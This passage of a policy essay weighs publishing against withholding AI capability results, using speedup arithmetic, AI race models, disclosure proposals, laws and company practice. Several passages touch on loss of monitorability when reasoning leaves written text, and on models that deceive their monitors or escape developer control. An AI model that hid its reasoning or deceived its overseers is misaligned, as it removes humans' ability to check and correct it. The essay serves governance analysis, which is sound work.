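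In September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new Astra model with a technique called recurrent depth. The technique runs data through some of the model's layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computing before writing anything down. This makes the model cheaper to run but leaves less of its reasoning in words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. As Hashim points out, a model with that limit would still have to write down much of its reasoning. Mint reports that OpenAI nevertheless described its ability to monitor Astra as "decreased" from the previous model.

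Several of the experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Christiano's preference for readable agents is a reason to withhold this result, because the technique gains efficiency by making the model less readable. Pachocki promised to share more details of Astra's architecture later. Outside researchers need them to judge how much of the model's reasoning they can still see, but competitors could use them to build their own version.

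### What others would have done anyway

Another reply to Christiano gave the most weight to whether someone else would have built the same system anyway. If an evaluator builds a mildly dangerous kind of agent in a controlled setting shortly before hobbyists would have, the public learns something early and is hardly worse off. If nobody else would have built one for years, or ever, the evaluator may have created the problem it meant to study.

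For a capability result, the effect on AI progress depends on how much the release speeds up research and how long it would have taken others to produce the same thing:

time gained ≈ increase in the pace of research × head start

By the rough formula that Kwa used, a 1% saving on all of a company's computing would make its research about 0.45% faster. If a release gave every developer that saving six months early, it would bring later developments forward by about 0.8 days. A 1.25x speedup of every experiment would make research about 11% faster, so releasing it six months early would bring later developments forward by about 20 days. If another group was going to publish the same speedup within a month, the release would bring them forward by only about three days.

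Head starts in AI can be very short. According to Christiano, several people independently discovered within two months of GPT-3's release that it gave better answers when it reasoned in writing. Many groups now work on kernel-writing agents, so one more such agent probably gives a head start of months at most.

An author who discounts the harm of publishing because others would soon have published similar results should discount the benefit too. If somebody else was about to show that KernelBench had underestimated the models, METR's study gave policymakers only a few extra months of accurate information.

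The test can also mislead when a whole field applies it. Suppose ten groups have the same result and each expects another to publish within a month. Each can correctly conclude that its own release would make little difference, even though the result might stay private for a year if all ten withheld it. The reply to Christiano warned of a similar trap, in which every leading laboratory builds something only because it expects the others to.

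A result is also hard to keep secret when many groups have it. If ten groups each independently have a 20% chance of publishing, the chance that none does is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A group that withholds its result alone will probably only delay publication. Its decision matters most when few others could produce the result, and frontier developers are most often in that position.

### The case for withholding

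Someone who favors withholding can accept that most releases have tiny effects on their own but object to their combined effect. If fifty groups a year each publish a result that makes AI arrive 0.8 days earlier, and the effects add up, AI arrives about 40 days earlier for each year this continues. None of the groups would find enough harm in its own result to justify withholding it, and each has an incentive to think its work is harmless, because publishing helps its members build a reputation and find better jobs.

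Lost time matters because some preparations can't easily be hurried. A legislature needs months or years to pass a law, and an agency needs time to hire people who understand the subject. Open publication could also leave safety research further behind other AI research, even while speeding up both. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), points out that safety work is likely to be fairly open anyway, so a general increase in openness would add less to it than to other AI research.

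A striking result also attracts attention and money. Christiano accepted this but thought that early investment would slow later progress by using up the easy improvements. That argument was stronger in 2023, when few people were working on agents. Christiano said that the later slowdown tends to be smaller in areas that already attract heavy investment. Agents have since become such an area. If speeding up progress by one day now slows it by only 0.2 days later, and later days are still worth twice as much, the net value is 0.2 × 2 − 1, or −0.6.

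Kernels may be an even worse case. Christiano guessed that r was above zero for software but well below zero for more or better chips. The value below zero means that progress on chips today leads to further progress later. A kernel is software, but it has the same effect as extra chips, so it isn't clear which guess applies. If r is −0.5, for example, the net value is −2.

Publication is also irreversible, so an author who is unsure has reason to wait if the information will still be useful in six months. If a published result turns out to be more useful than its author realized, the author can't take it back. A reader of Christiano's post worried about this and wanted evaluators to be ready to stop sharing if one of their analyses led to much stronger models.

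Christiano answered that no option is safe by default, because keeping the public ignorant of AI capabilities could also end in catastrophe. He thought the information would do the most good within the next few years, while AI could still take people by surprise. A delay would use up some of that time. Another reader added that secrecy can leave safety researchers uninformed, and recalled that the first popular language-model agents had caught many of them unprepared.

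An author could avoid some of this harm by telling governments privately, without the publicity that attracts investors and rivals. But officials would have to trust the author, since outsiders could not look for mistakes. Sakana's false speedups show how much outside checks can matter. Voters, journalists and most safety researchers also wouldn't learn the result.

### Openness and the race between developers

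Bostrom thought speed was one of the less important effects of openness, because a little more openness would change the pace of AI only modestly. He was more concerned that openness would narrow the gaps between the leading developers. If developers all have the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can build systems close to the best.

A small lead over competitors makes it hard for a developer to be careful. Bostrom's example is a developer that needs six months to build and test controls after the rest of its system works. It can take that time if it leads by a year, but if it leads by only a month, it must either skip the work or fall behind a competitor that does. A developer with a small lead faces the same choice if a safe system runs more slowly than an unsafe one. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least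 one will go ahead without safeguards.

On the other hand, openness has political benefits because it makes a small group less likely to keep the gains from advanced AI for itself. Outsiders can also help with safety, where developers may deceive themselves more easily than they do about performance. Bostrom still judged that tighter competition, on balance, increased the risk of catastrophe.

He distinguished between kinds of openness. Publishing information about capabilities and plans helps governments and the public prepare, and most of this benefit doesn't require technical details or code. METR's release roughly followed this approach, although the kernels it published are code as well as evidence of capability.

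The case for withholding results is also weaker if the dangerous stage is far off, because the results would have spread by then anyway and publishing them now won't narrow the final lead. A developer could start open and close later, although nobody could then take its early openness as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. In 2017 it was reasonable to think the dangerous stage was far away, but that is harder to argue in late 2026, now that METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled.

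Publishing capability results can also affect a race by showing rivals how close they are. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can move faster by skimping on safety. In the model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to one another, and when they know more about one another's capabilities. The paper describes the last result as surprising.

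In that model, the team with the best performance always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Each of two rivals has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety costs performance, so each rival's performance is k = x − s. The chance that rival A beats rival B is:

chance = e^(m × k_A) ÷ (e^(m × k_A) + e^(m × k_B))

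The number m measures how decisive the race is. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss, and when m is very large, the better performer almost always wins. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. If the technology works, a competitor's payoff is 1 for winning and 1 − η for losing to a rival, where η measures how much the competitor minds losing. A disaster is worth 0.

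Suppose the rivals are equally capable and know it, and neither values the other's success (η = 1). If both are fully careful, each has a 50% chance of winning safely. The table shows the result if one of them cuts its safety level to 0.8.

| | m = 1 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Its chance of winning | 55% | 88% |
| Its chance of winning safely | 44% | 70% |

When m is 1, a rival that cuts corners leaves itself worse off, so neither does. When m is 10, a rival gains by cutting corners, and the other has the same reason to follow. Under these formulas, two equal rivals will settle at a safety level of 2 ÷ (m × η) or 1, whichever is smaller. With m = 10 and η = 1, the safety level is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

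Equal rivals who learn that they are equal may therefore become more reckless. But rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, because the leader is far enough ahead to be careful and the other has little hope of catching up. Across all possible gaps, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge unless the race was highly decisive. In a plain-language summary, they note that the leading AI laboratories regularly publish their capabilities and still invest heavily in safety, contrary to what the 2013 model would predict. They also warn against relying too much on any single model, including their own.

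It isn't obvious how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when developers are improving an existing technology, and not very decisive when they are still searching for something that works. New language models mostly build on earlier ones, which suggests that the race is fairly decisive and that publishing could be risky. But a company that falls behind with one model can lead with the next, and the formula describes a race with a single winner.

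These models also apply to some capability results much more than to others. METR's kernel study revealed almost nothing about which developer was ahead, because it tested AI models that anyone could use, whereas a frontier developer does reveal this when it publishes the speedup from its best internal agent. A reader of Christiano's post suggested avoiding this by publishing only the best score on each task across all AI models, without naming the model that achieved it. The public would learn what AI can do, and developers would have less reason to compete for first place.

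Releasing code can change the gap between rivals as well as reveal it. *Racing to the precipice* and the model with luck both treat capabilities as fixed, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* considers what happens when a rival that is behind catches up. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind avoids a risky technology until it has caught up, so helping it could raise the risk. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same research found that a large gap is more dangerous than a small one when the rivals are very hostile. In that case, publishing a kernel could in theory make the race safer by narrowing the gap.

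*The IAEA Solution* examines a bargain in which the leading developer shares some of its discoveries and its rival agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of winning are high, it holds only for some sizes of the gap between the two developers. A developer that has already given its discoveries away can't offer them in such a bargain.

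### The case against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used to think that openness was bad because it would intensify the race. He had changed his mind by April 2025, when the group published his *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI as an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, so he thinks keeping results secret no longer slows them much.

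Kokotajlo guessed that a new capability typically existed inside a company for three to nine months before the public heard of it. He predicted that the builders of AGI would keep it secret for longer while they used it to automate their research, because they would fear public alarm, faster competition and government intervention. Perhaps a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. A system that deceived them could escape notice, and even if they judged it correctly, the same small group would control a technology that could help them take over the government.

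He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He argues that secrecy about AGI would likewise mostly keep information from the company's own country, while China's government would probably find out.

Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the newest systems can do, and outside scientists to study them, without terrorists getting the weights. Under his proposal, once a company's models reached certain benchmark scores, the company would publish its best internal results on all the capabilities of interest. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally. It would also publish its argument that its systems are safe, and let employees criticize that argument in public without asking permission. Kokotajlo accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner,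 but he expects 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to go into finding the systems' flaws.

One reader objected that this leaves out American competitors, who don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Internal scores would help rivals choose research directions and persuade investors. With access to the models, rivals could also train their own models on the outputs (distillation). The reader suspected that the speedup for rivals could be large. Companies that are careful about secrecy may also be more careful about safety, so forced disclosure could put them at a disadvantage to more reckless companies.

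Another reader replied that people in the industry and their investors already mostly know what is going on. Everyone else hears rumors, which are easy to dismiss as hype until a company confirms them. On this view, the public learns much more from disclosure than competitors do. A company could also keep the leak through distillation small by limiting how much text each researcher can generate and having people audit about one transcript in a thousand.

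The two readers disagree mainly about how much rivals would learn, which probably depends on the measure. Rivals can learn from a table of scores what is possible, but not how to do it. A company that publishes an argument for its system's safety may describe how it built the system, and model access gives rivals material to train on. A company that adopted the measures alone would help its rivals and learn nothing from them, whereas a rule for the whole industry would also give it their results.

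## Disclosure procedures proposed by researchers

Under Kokotajlo's plan, a company would have to open its best models and results to outsiders once the models reached certain scores. Other researchers have proposed very different procedures. Most of those from before 2025 aim to prevent misuse, and some of their questions have no sensible answer for a result such as a faster kernel. Several newer proposals deal with acceleration directly, and a few restrict what a company may do with a model in private, regardless of what it publishes.

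### A test built for misuse

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, by Shevlane and Dafoe, offers a detailed test for misuse to researchers deciding whether to publish and how much to disclose. Researchers compare how much a release would help attackers with how much it would help defenders, and can then publish everything, publish some parts, or share the work only with other scientists.

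How much attackers gain from a publication depends on whether they can use the knowledge and whether they would have discovered it or gotten it from one another anyway. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the research but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. Defenders gain if they learn something new from the publication and an effective defense exists that is cheap enough to put in place wherever people need it.

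Software flaws usually do well on this test because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many users receive it automatically. Locks do much worse. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

Shevlane and Dafoe think that many misuses of AI, like flaws in physical locks, are harder to fix than software flaws. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, for example, exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which no patch can fix. Yet both sides of the 2019 argument over GPT-2 borrowed their ideas from software security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. One of the two students who rebuilt the model objected that software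 researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

The framework leaves out structural harms such as unemployment and military instability, and a general speedup of AI research is a harm of this kind. But the half about attackers still applies if the author replaces the attacker with any developer who would use the result to move faster. For a good kernel-writing agent, the Goldilocks zone contains developers with plenty of chips but few kernel engineers. When only a few groups could have made the discovery, the zone also includes the discoverer's strongest rivals.

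The argument that disclosure helps defenders mostly fails for results that make AI training cheaper, because defenders cannot patch against cheaper training as they would a software flaw. The closest thing to a defense is preparation by governments and safety researchers.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse, common in kernel research, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They propose that authors instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This test is stricter than estimating the counterfactual effect of a single release, because small effects from many releases can add up.

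### Review before publication

Partnership on AI addressed its six recommendations to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. In the 2021 white paper, each group gets two:

- Researchers should disclose more about their work in their papers and make it normal to discuss the work's consequences.
- Research leaders should review possible consequences earlier in a project and praise people who identify bad ones.
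- Conferences and journals should make engagement with consequences part of peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

These recommendations cover misuse, accidents and other unintended effects, so an author could discuss acceleration under them. But they give more guidance on who should consider the consequences than on which results to withhold, and a team that followed all of them could still disagree about whether to release a kernel.

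Partnership on AI also lists ways to time a release. An author can wait until safeguards are ready, or release the work in stages. They can also wait for an event, such as another group coming close to publishing, or announce a date when they will release the work or reconsider whether to release it. It is hard to say when safeguards against accelerating AI research would be ready, so a fixed date or an outside event gives the author a clearer point at which to stop waiting.

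A researcher who finds a flaw in software can warn the company that wrote it, but Partnership on AI found it unclear whom an AI researcher should warn. It also described several ways caution could fail. A competitor might launch its own system while a careful group is still working on safeguards, or a student might rebuild a system from the parts its authors thought safe to publish.

In a survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 59% of researchers supported some form of review for work with "some chance of adverse impact". The survey is from 2019, and only 17% of the people invited took part, so it is weak evidence about researchers' views today.

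The same survey suggests that researchers would care who did the reviewing. Respondents rated how much they trusted different organizations to shape advanced AI, on a scale from 0 to 3. Scientific associations scored above 2 and Partnership on AI scored 1.89, while the US military scored 0.73 among respondents working in the United States. A review board of scientists would probably have met less resistance than one run by a government, at least in 2019.

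### Holding results until somebody else publishes

In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues proposed three measures that companies trying to build very advanced AI could use together. They were concerned about acceleration as well as misuse.

Wasil and colleagues proposed a review board with at least one member from each of a company's technical safety, governance and security teams. The board would read the abstract of a planned paper, let harmless work through and examine the rest. It could recommend publication, redaction or secrecy, and each company would choose whether to make the board's decisions binding. Wasil and colleagues expected only 3 to 10 major decisions to need a full review, apparently per year. They wanted researchers to consult the board early, particularly before large training runs, because changing course is harder once a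 paper is written.

The researchers would also fill out a questionnaire. One question is how the work would affect acceleration and the race between developers. As a follow-up, the company would imagine that it lacked the result and a rival had released it, then consider whether the release would make its own work easier or pressure it to move faster. This is a good test for a kernel, because a company's engineers know quite well what they would do with a competitor's code. Another question is what would happen if every group released work of this kind, which is close to Shevlane and Dafoe's test.

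The third measure, called responsive release, addresses the risk that researchers who keep a result secret will lose credit for it. In the 17th century, Robert Hooke avoided this by publishing his law of springs as an anagram, which let him prove later that he had known it. Under responsive release, a team writes its paper, adds a timestamp and a short explanation of why it is withholding the work, and stores everything in an encrypted repository. It publishes when another group releases something similar, or after a set time if nobody does.

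The set time matters because if every group waits for another to publish, nothing comes out until the deadline passes. Wasil and colleagues admit that people will disagree about which results are similar enough to trigger a release, and that useful safety information may come out late. They would let a team appeal for an exemption.

Responsive release delays other developers, but the company that made the discovery can use it during the delay. Wasil and colleagues count a longer lead for a careful developer as a benefit. The same policy would do harm if the developer were reckless.

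### Organizations that kept research private by default

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, announced that it would keep most of its new results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. MIRI adopted this policy because it feared that a better theoretical understanding of AI would also help people build more capable systems faster.

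At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the main research it had kept private had largely fallen short of its leaders' hopes. Outsiders had seen little of the work, so they could not easily learn from its failure or judge whether it had been dangerous. In 2024, MIRI prioritized policy work and public communication over technical research.

Conjecture, an AI company in London, published its internal policy on discussing projects in 2022. The policy classes each project as secret, private or public. Staff may discuss secret projects only with named people, private ones only within a fixed group, and public ones with anyone. Wasil and colleagues cite the policy as an early attempt at such rules and recommend more research on them.

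They also show why it helps to limit the number of people who know. Suppose each employee has a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret, independently of the others. If n people know it, then:

chance of a leak = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

The chance that a secret leaks is 92% if 500 people know it and 39% if 100 people do. The paper gives 60% for 100 people, but that is the chance that the secret holds. Secrecy was much easier for MIRI's small staff than it would be for a frontier developer that uses a new training method throughout the company, so such a developer should not count on keeping the method secret for long.

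### Warning the people who can respond

Some proposals call for sending information to a few people who can act on it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) draws on 66 expert interviews to adapt a disclosure practice from software security. Anyone who finds a dangerous capability, whether a developer, an outside tester or an independent researcher, would report it to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would pass serious reports to defenders, such as the agency responsible for the threatened infrastructure, so the finder would not have to work out whom to warn.

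In one of their imagined cases, a company discovers partway through training that its model is very good at breaking into critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, who alerts the US cybersecurity agency. The government and the company then use the model to find and repair weaknesses. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little.

The plan works because defenders can repair something before attackers catch up, but they have nothing comparable to do when an agent makes training cheaper. The definition O'Brien and colleagues use covers weapons, hacking and the evasion of human control, but doesn't list faster AI research. They note that many experts found current definitions too vague. Companies might flood the coordinator with reports to avoid liability, or stay silent because they aren't sure the law would protect them.

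*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) specifically addresses AI that speeds up AI research. The paper has authors from American and Chinese institutions, and its recommendations came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. One recommendation is that frontier developers rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises or grows because of AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally.

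The developer would decide when to report, based on the risk that results from faster research. The measure should be in place by the time AI agents can dramatically speed up progress toward catastrophic capabilities. Clymer and colleagues define this as agents reaching such capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training. The paper describes these thresholds as nonbinding aids to communication.

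The paper's main concern is that governments will learn too late about the models companies use internally. When the paper was written, the American and British AI institutes tested models only before public release and had no way to track internal use. The paper suggests testing internal models continuously, or interviewing and surveying technical staff. It adds that governments may need new legal powers to act on what they learn.

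A weakness of the proposal is that the report covers a risk but not the speedup that leads to it. If research suddenly becomes twice as fast but no model is yet dangerous, a developer could reasonably say that it has nothing to report. By the time it has something to report, the government may have lost months it could have used to prepare.

### Informing the public about unreleased models

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing only before release treats unreleased models as safe, although their developers already use them and they could be stolen. It accepts that security sometimes requires secrecy, but asks companies to publish their policies for deciding when to build larger models, when to disclose dangerous capabilities and how to manage internal use. It also asks for stronger whistleblower protections, since outsiders otherwise have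 little assurance that a company is following its policies.

In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an independent organization, test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and review confidential evidence about whether the companies' agents might deliberately cause harm. METR chose the questions and first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public evidence could appear in the public version.

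METR has also published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR wants developers to share more about how they train models and what their internal models can do. Information too sensitive for the public could go to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR recognizes that disclosure could leak competitive information. It could also discourage companies from looking for risks they would then have to report.

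Ajeya Cotra, who ran the process behind METR's joint report, is doubtful about relying on auditors' judgment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that companies don't yet make standardized safety claims that an auditor could check, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control. She argues that safety standards can't develop if the evidence stays hidden. The same argument applies to evidence about the acceleration of AI research, because methods for measuring it are still changing.

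The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, as Cotra (2026) describes it in *Total research transparency would be nice*, is an agreement under which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI and let each other see all AI research. Roughly, anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code, and could run the same experiments. If either country objected to something, the two would discuss it and might agree to ban it.

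Under such an agreement, publishing an agent that halves training costs would be much less dangerous and could reduce risk, because the two governments could limit how developers used it. Without the agreement, total transparency could increase risk, because it would give every developer the speedup and no reason to slow down.

### Limits on using models in private

By late 2026, several people wanted rules for the research itself. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, an October expert brief for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argued that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. More specific plans followed in November.

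*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post by annawang (2026), suggests that lawmakers set a waiting period before developers can deploy a new model internally, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. Until the period ended, staff could use that version only for safety testing, though they could continue training it. The rule would apply to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete the waiting period. The hash would prove which version the developer tested, but the auditor could not use it to learn what the model can do.

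*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes a related proposal. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants a five-part law that would, among other things, limit how fast AI systems can build their own successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. A government agency could extend the wait. Companies would also have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and report serious incidents.

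Neither plan requires the company to show the model to the public. On November 24, Brinton proposed in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI* that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models in their internal research. He argued that the gap between public and internal models makes companies less transparent and intensifies the race. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic began using Mythos internally on February 24, 2026, and had still not released it to the public four months later.

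On December 2, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed amending Amodei's waiting period so that a model must be in public use for at least 90 days before it can help build its successor (Patel, 2026, *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*). Without this rule, Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen, because preparing a public release takes work that doesn't speed up a company's research. The released version could have safeguards against misuse, and could even refuse to do advanced AI research.

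One objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a company that can't trust its safeguards enough to release a model has even less reason to trust that model to build the next one. This reply is persuasive when the danger comes from the model itself, since a model that deceives its monitors could do great damage inside a company. It is weaker when the danger comes from users, because a company can deny would-be bioweapon makers internal access much more easily than it can stop every determined member of the public from bypassing its safeguards.

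Public release also helps foreign rivals, who can learn from the models' outputs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. It concludes that withholding models from the public would probably preserve the American lead and might widen it. Brinton thinks the United States could keep its lead under his rule, but ChinaTalk's estimate suggests the lead would be smaller than if companies kept their best models private.

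### What the law already requires

The California law SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the closest thing to a legal duty to report on internal AI research. It requires the largest frontier developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries, every three months by default, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

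The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. Faster AI research isn't one of these causes, so a developer whose agent made research twice as fast would have to mention it only if it affected the assessment of a listed risk.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ operations. This threshold can miss gains in efficiency. Faster kernels do the same operations in less time, so the count does not change. A training method that needs half as many operations could bring an equally capable model below the threshold. The Act also generally exempts research on models that a company has not yet put on the market.

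A 2023 US executive order also created reporting requirements for developers of powerful models. O'Brien and colleagues hoped to strengthen these requirements, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. METR, in its advice on the government's later AI Action Plan, recommended preparing to require reports of training runs above some scale. It separately recommended measuring how far the leading developers have automated their research. Measuring automation would be more useful for detecting acceleration, because a company's research can speed up a great deal without any single training run getting larger.

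### One agent under three procedures

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer builds an agent that rewrites training code and halves the cost of training a model of the same quality. The agent consists of a new, unreleased model and a scaffold. Rivals would need about six months to achieve the same saving.

If the saving applied to all of the developer's experiments, it would be like having twice as many chips. By the rough formula Kwa used, research would go about 1.37 (2^0.45) times as fast, so the developer would gain about 2.2 months of progress over six months. The table compares the outcomes under three of the proposals.

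| | Responsive release (Wasil and colleagues) | Warning to the home government (Clymer and colleagues) | Public release for 90 days first (Patel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company, advised by its review board | The company | The law |
| Test | Would the result speed up rivals or intensify the race? | Has a potentially catastrophic risk arisen or grown? | Has the model been in public use for 90 days? |
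| Who gets information first | Company staff and the board | The home government, if the test is met | Users of the model |
| Private use of the agent | Immediately | Immediately | After 90 days |

Under responsive release, the board would almost certainly recommend secrecy. The company would withhold its paper until a rival announced a similar saving, and until then only the company would benefit from the 2.2 months saved. Whether that made the world safer would depend on whether the company spent the extra time on safety or on extending its lead.

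Whether the company must report the agent under the government procedure depends on how one reads the test. Cheaper training isn't a catastrophe, so a narrow reading would let the company say nothing until one of its cheaper models turned out to be dangerous. A broad reading would require it to report the agent now, because halving the cost of training brings every dangerous capability closer. Officials would then have some time to prepare, but the proposal wouldn't stop the company from using the agent in the meantime.

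Patel's rule would stop it, at least for a while. Waiting 90 days would set the company back about 33 days. But the public might still not learn about the saving in training costs. If the released model refused to do advanced AI research, users could test only its other abilities, such as poetry and programming.

Patel's rule applies to models, so if the company had instead built the agent by putting a new scaffold around a model that had been public for a year, it could use the agent the same day without telling anyone. The result under the other two procedures would be the same as before, because they test what the agent can do, regardless of which part is new.

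## What AI developers publish and what they hold back

Most of these procedures are still proposals, so each company decides what to publish. Companies that withhold a result usually say that criminals could misuse it, that it would speed up AI development in general, or that competitors would profit from it. These reasons often lead to the same decision, so outsiders can't easily tell which one a company acted on.

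### OpenAI from its Charter to GPT-4

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to share its research. In January 2016 one of its founders, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to the others that they should become less open as they got closer to building advanced AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI published the email in 2024, during a legal dispute with Elon Musk.

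OpenAI released a public version of the plan in April 2018 in its Charter, a statement of principles. It wrote that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that it expected to share more research on safety, policy and standards instead. "Safety and security" could cover both misuse and acceleration, and OpenAI also warned in the Charter of a late race to build AGI that would leave no time for precautions. It gave no commercial reason for publishing less, but it had almost nothing to sell at the time.

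OpenAI first tested the policy with GPT-2. In February 2019 it published a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the full version, the training data and the training code. It cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news and impersonation. OpenAI admitted that others could rebuild the model, but hoped that few would do so at first. It promised to discuss the decision again in six months.

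OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That finding doesn't settle whether the delay was worthwhile, because the model may never have been dangerous. Critics such as Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at NVIDIA and Caltech, had accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its work impossible to reproduce. Two students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, rebuilt GPT-2 with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and posted their model more than two months before OpenAI released the full version.

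OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, the 2020 successor to GPT-2, and sold access over the internet instead. The first reason it gave was that sales would help pay for its research. It also said that few people could run such a large model themselves, and that it could cut off customers who abused the service.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the method too. The technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training data, training method and amount of compute, because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Sutskever, by then chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though this would change. His statement is unusually good evidence of OpenAI's motives, because a company rarely gains by admitting that its commercial motive is the stronger one.

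Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI also asked expert forecasters how the timing and publicity of the release would affect the race between developers. They predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly would both slow the race. OpenAI published these predictions and launched without the extra delay.

### Google and Anthropic in 2023

Google published less for competitive reasons. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023 Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff they could share papers only after the company had turned the work into products. Dean said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. ChatGPT is built on the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017.

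In April 2025, seven current and former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company had tightened its publication rules further, with a stricter review process that included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Employees said the company was most reluctant to publish ideas that rivals could use, or findings that made its Gemini models look worse than others. Google DeepMind still publishes a great deal, but sometimes after a delay. For example, when it announced AlphaEvolve that May, its data centers had already been using a rule the system found for assigning jobs for more than a year.

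In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It defined this research as work that makes AI systems better at any sort of task, including work that makes language models more efficient, so a faster training kernel would count.

Anthropic said that demonstrating a capability can speed up progress even if nobody publishes the method. It trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This standard depends on how much a release would add to what is already public, so it restricts a company more as the company moves ahead of its rivals.

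The line between what Anthropic published and what it held back is less clear in practice than in its policy. The company published methods for making models more helpful and honest, such as Constitutional AI, which reduces the need for human feedback in training. Anthropic acknowledged that such methods are often commercially valuable and that safety researchers disagree about whether some of them count as safety research.

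### DeepSeek's open-source week

Ten days after METR's February 2025 study noted that DeepSeek kept its kernels private, the Chinese company began releasing some of them. Over five days it published:

- FlashMLA, an attention kernel for NVIDIA's Hopper chips
- DeepEP, which moves data between chips in mixture-of-experts models
- DeepGEMM, a library for multiplying matrices of 8-bit numbers
- DualPipe and a load balancer, which keep chips from standing idle
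- 3FS, a file system for training data

DeepSeek timed DeepGEMM against an NVIDIA library that it had carefully tuned itself, and reported speedups of up to 2.7x.

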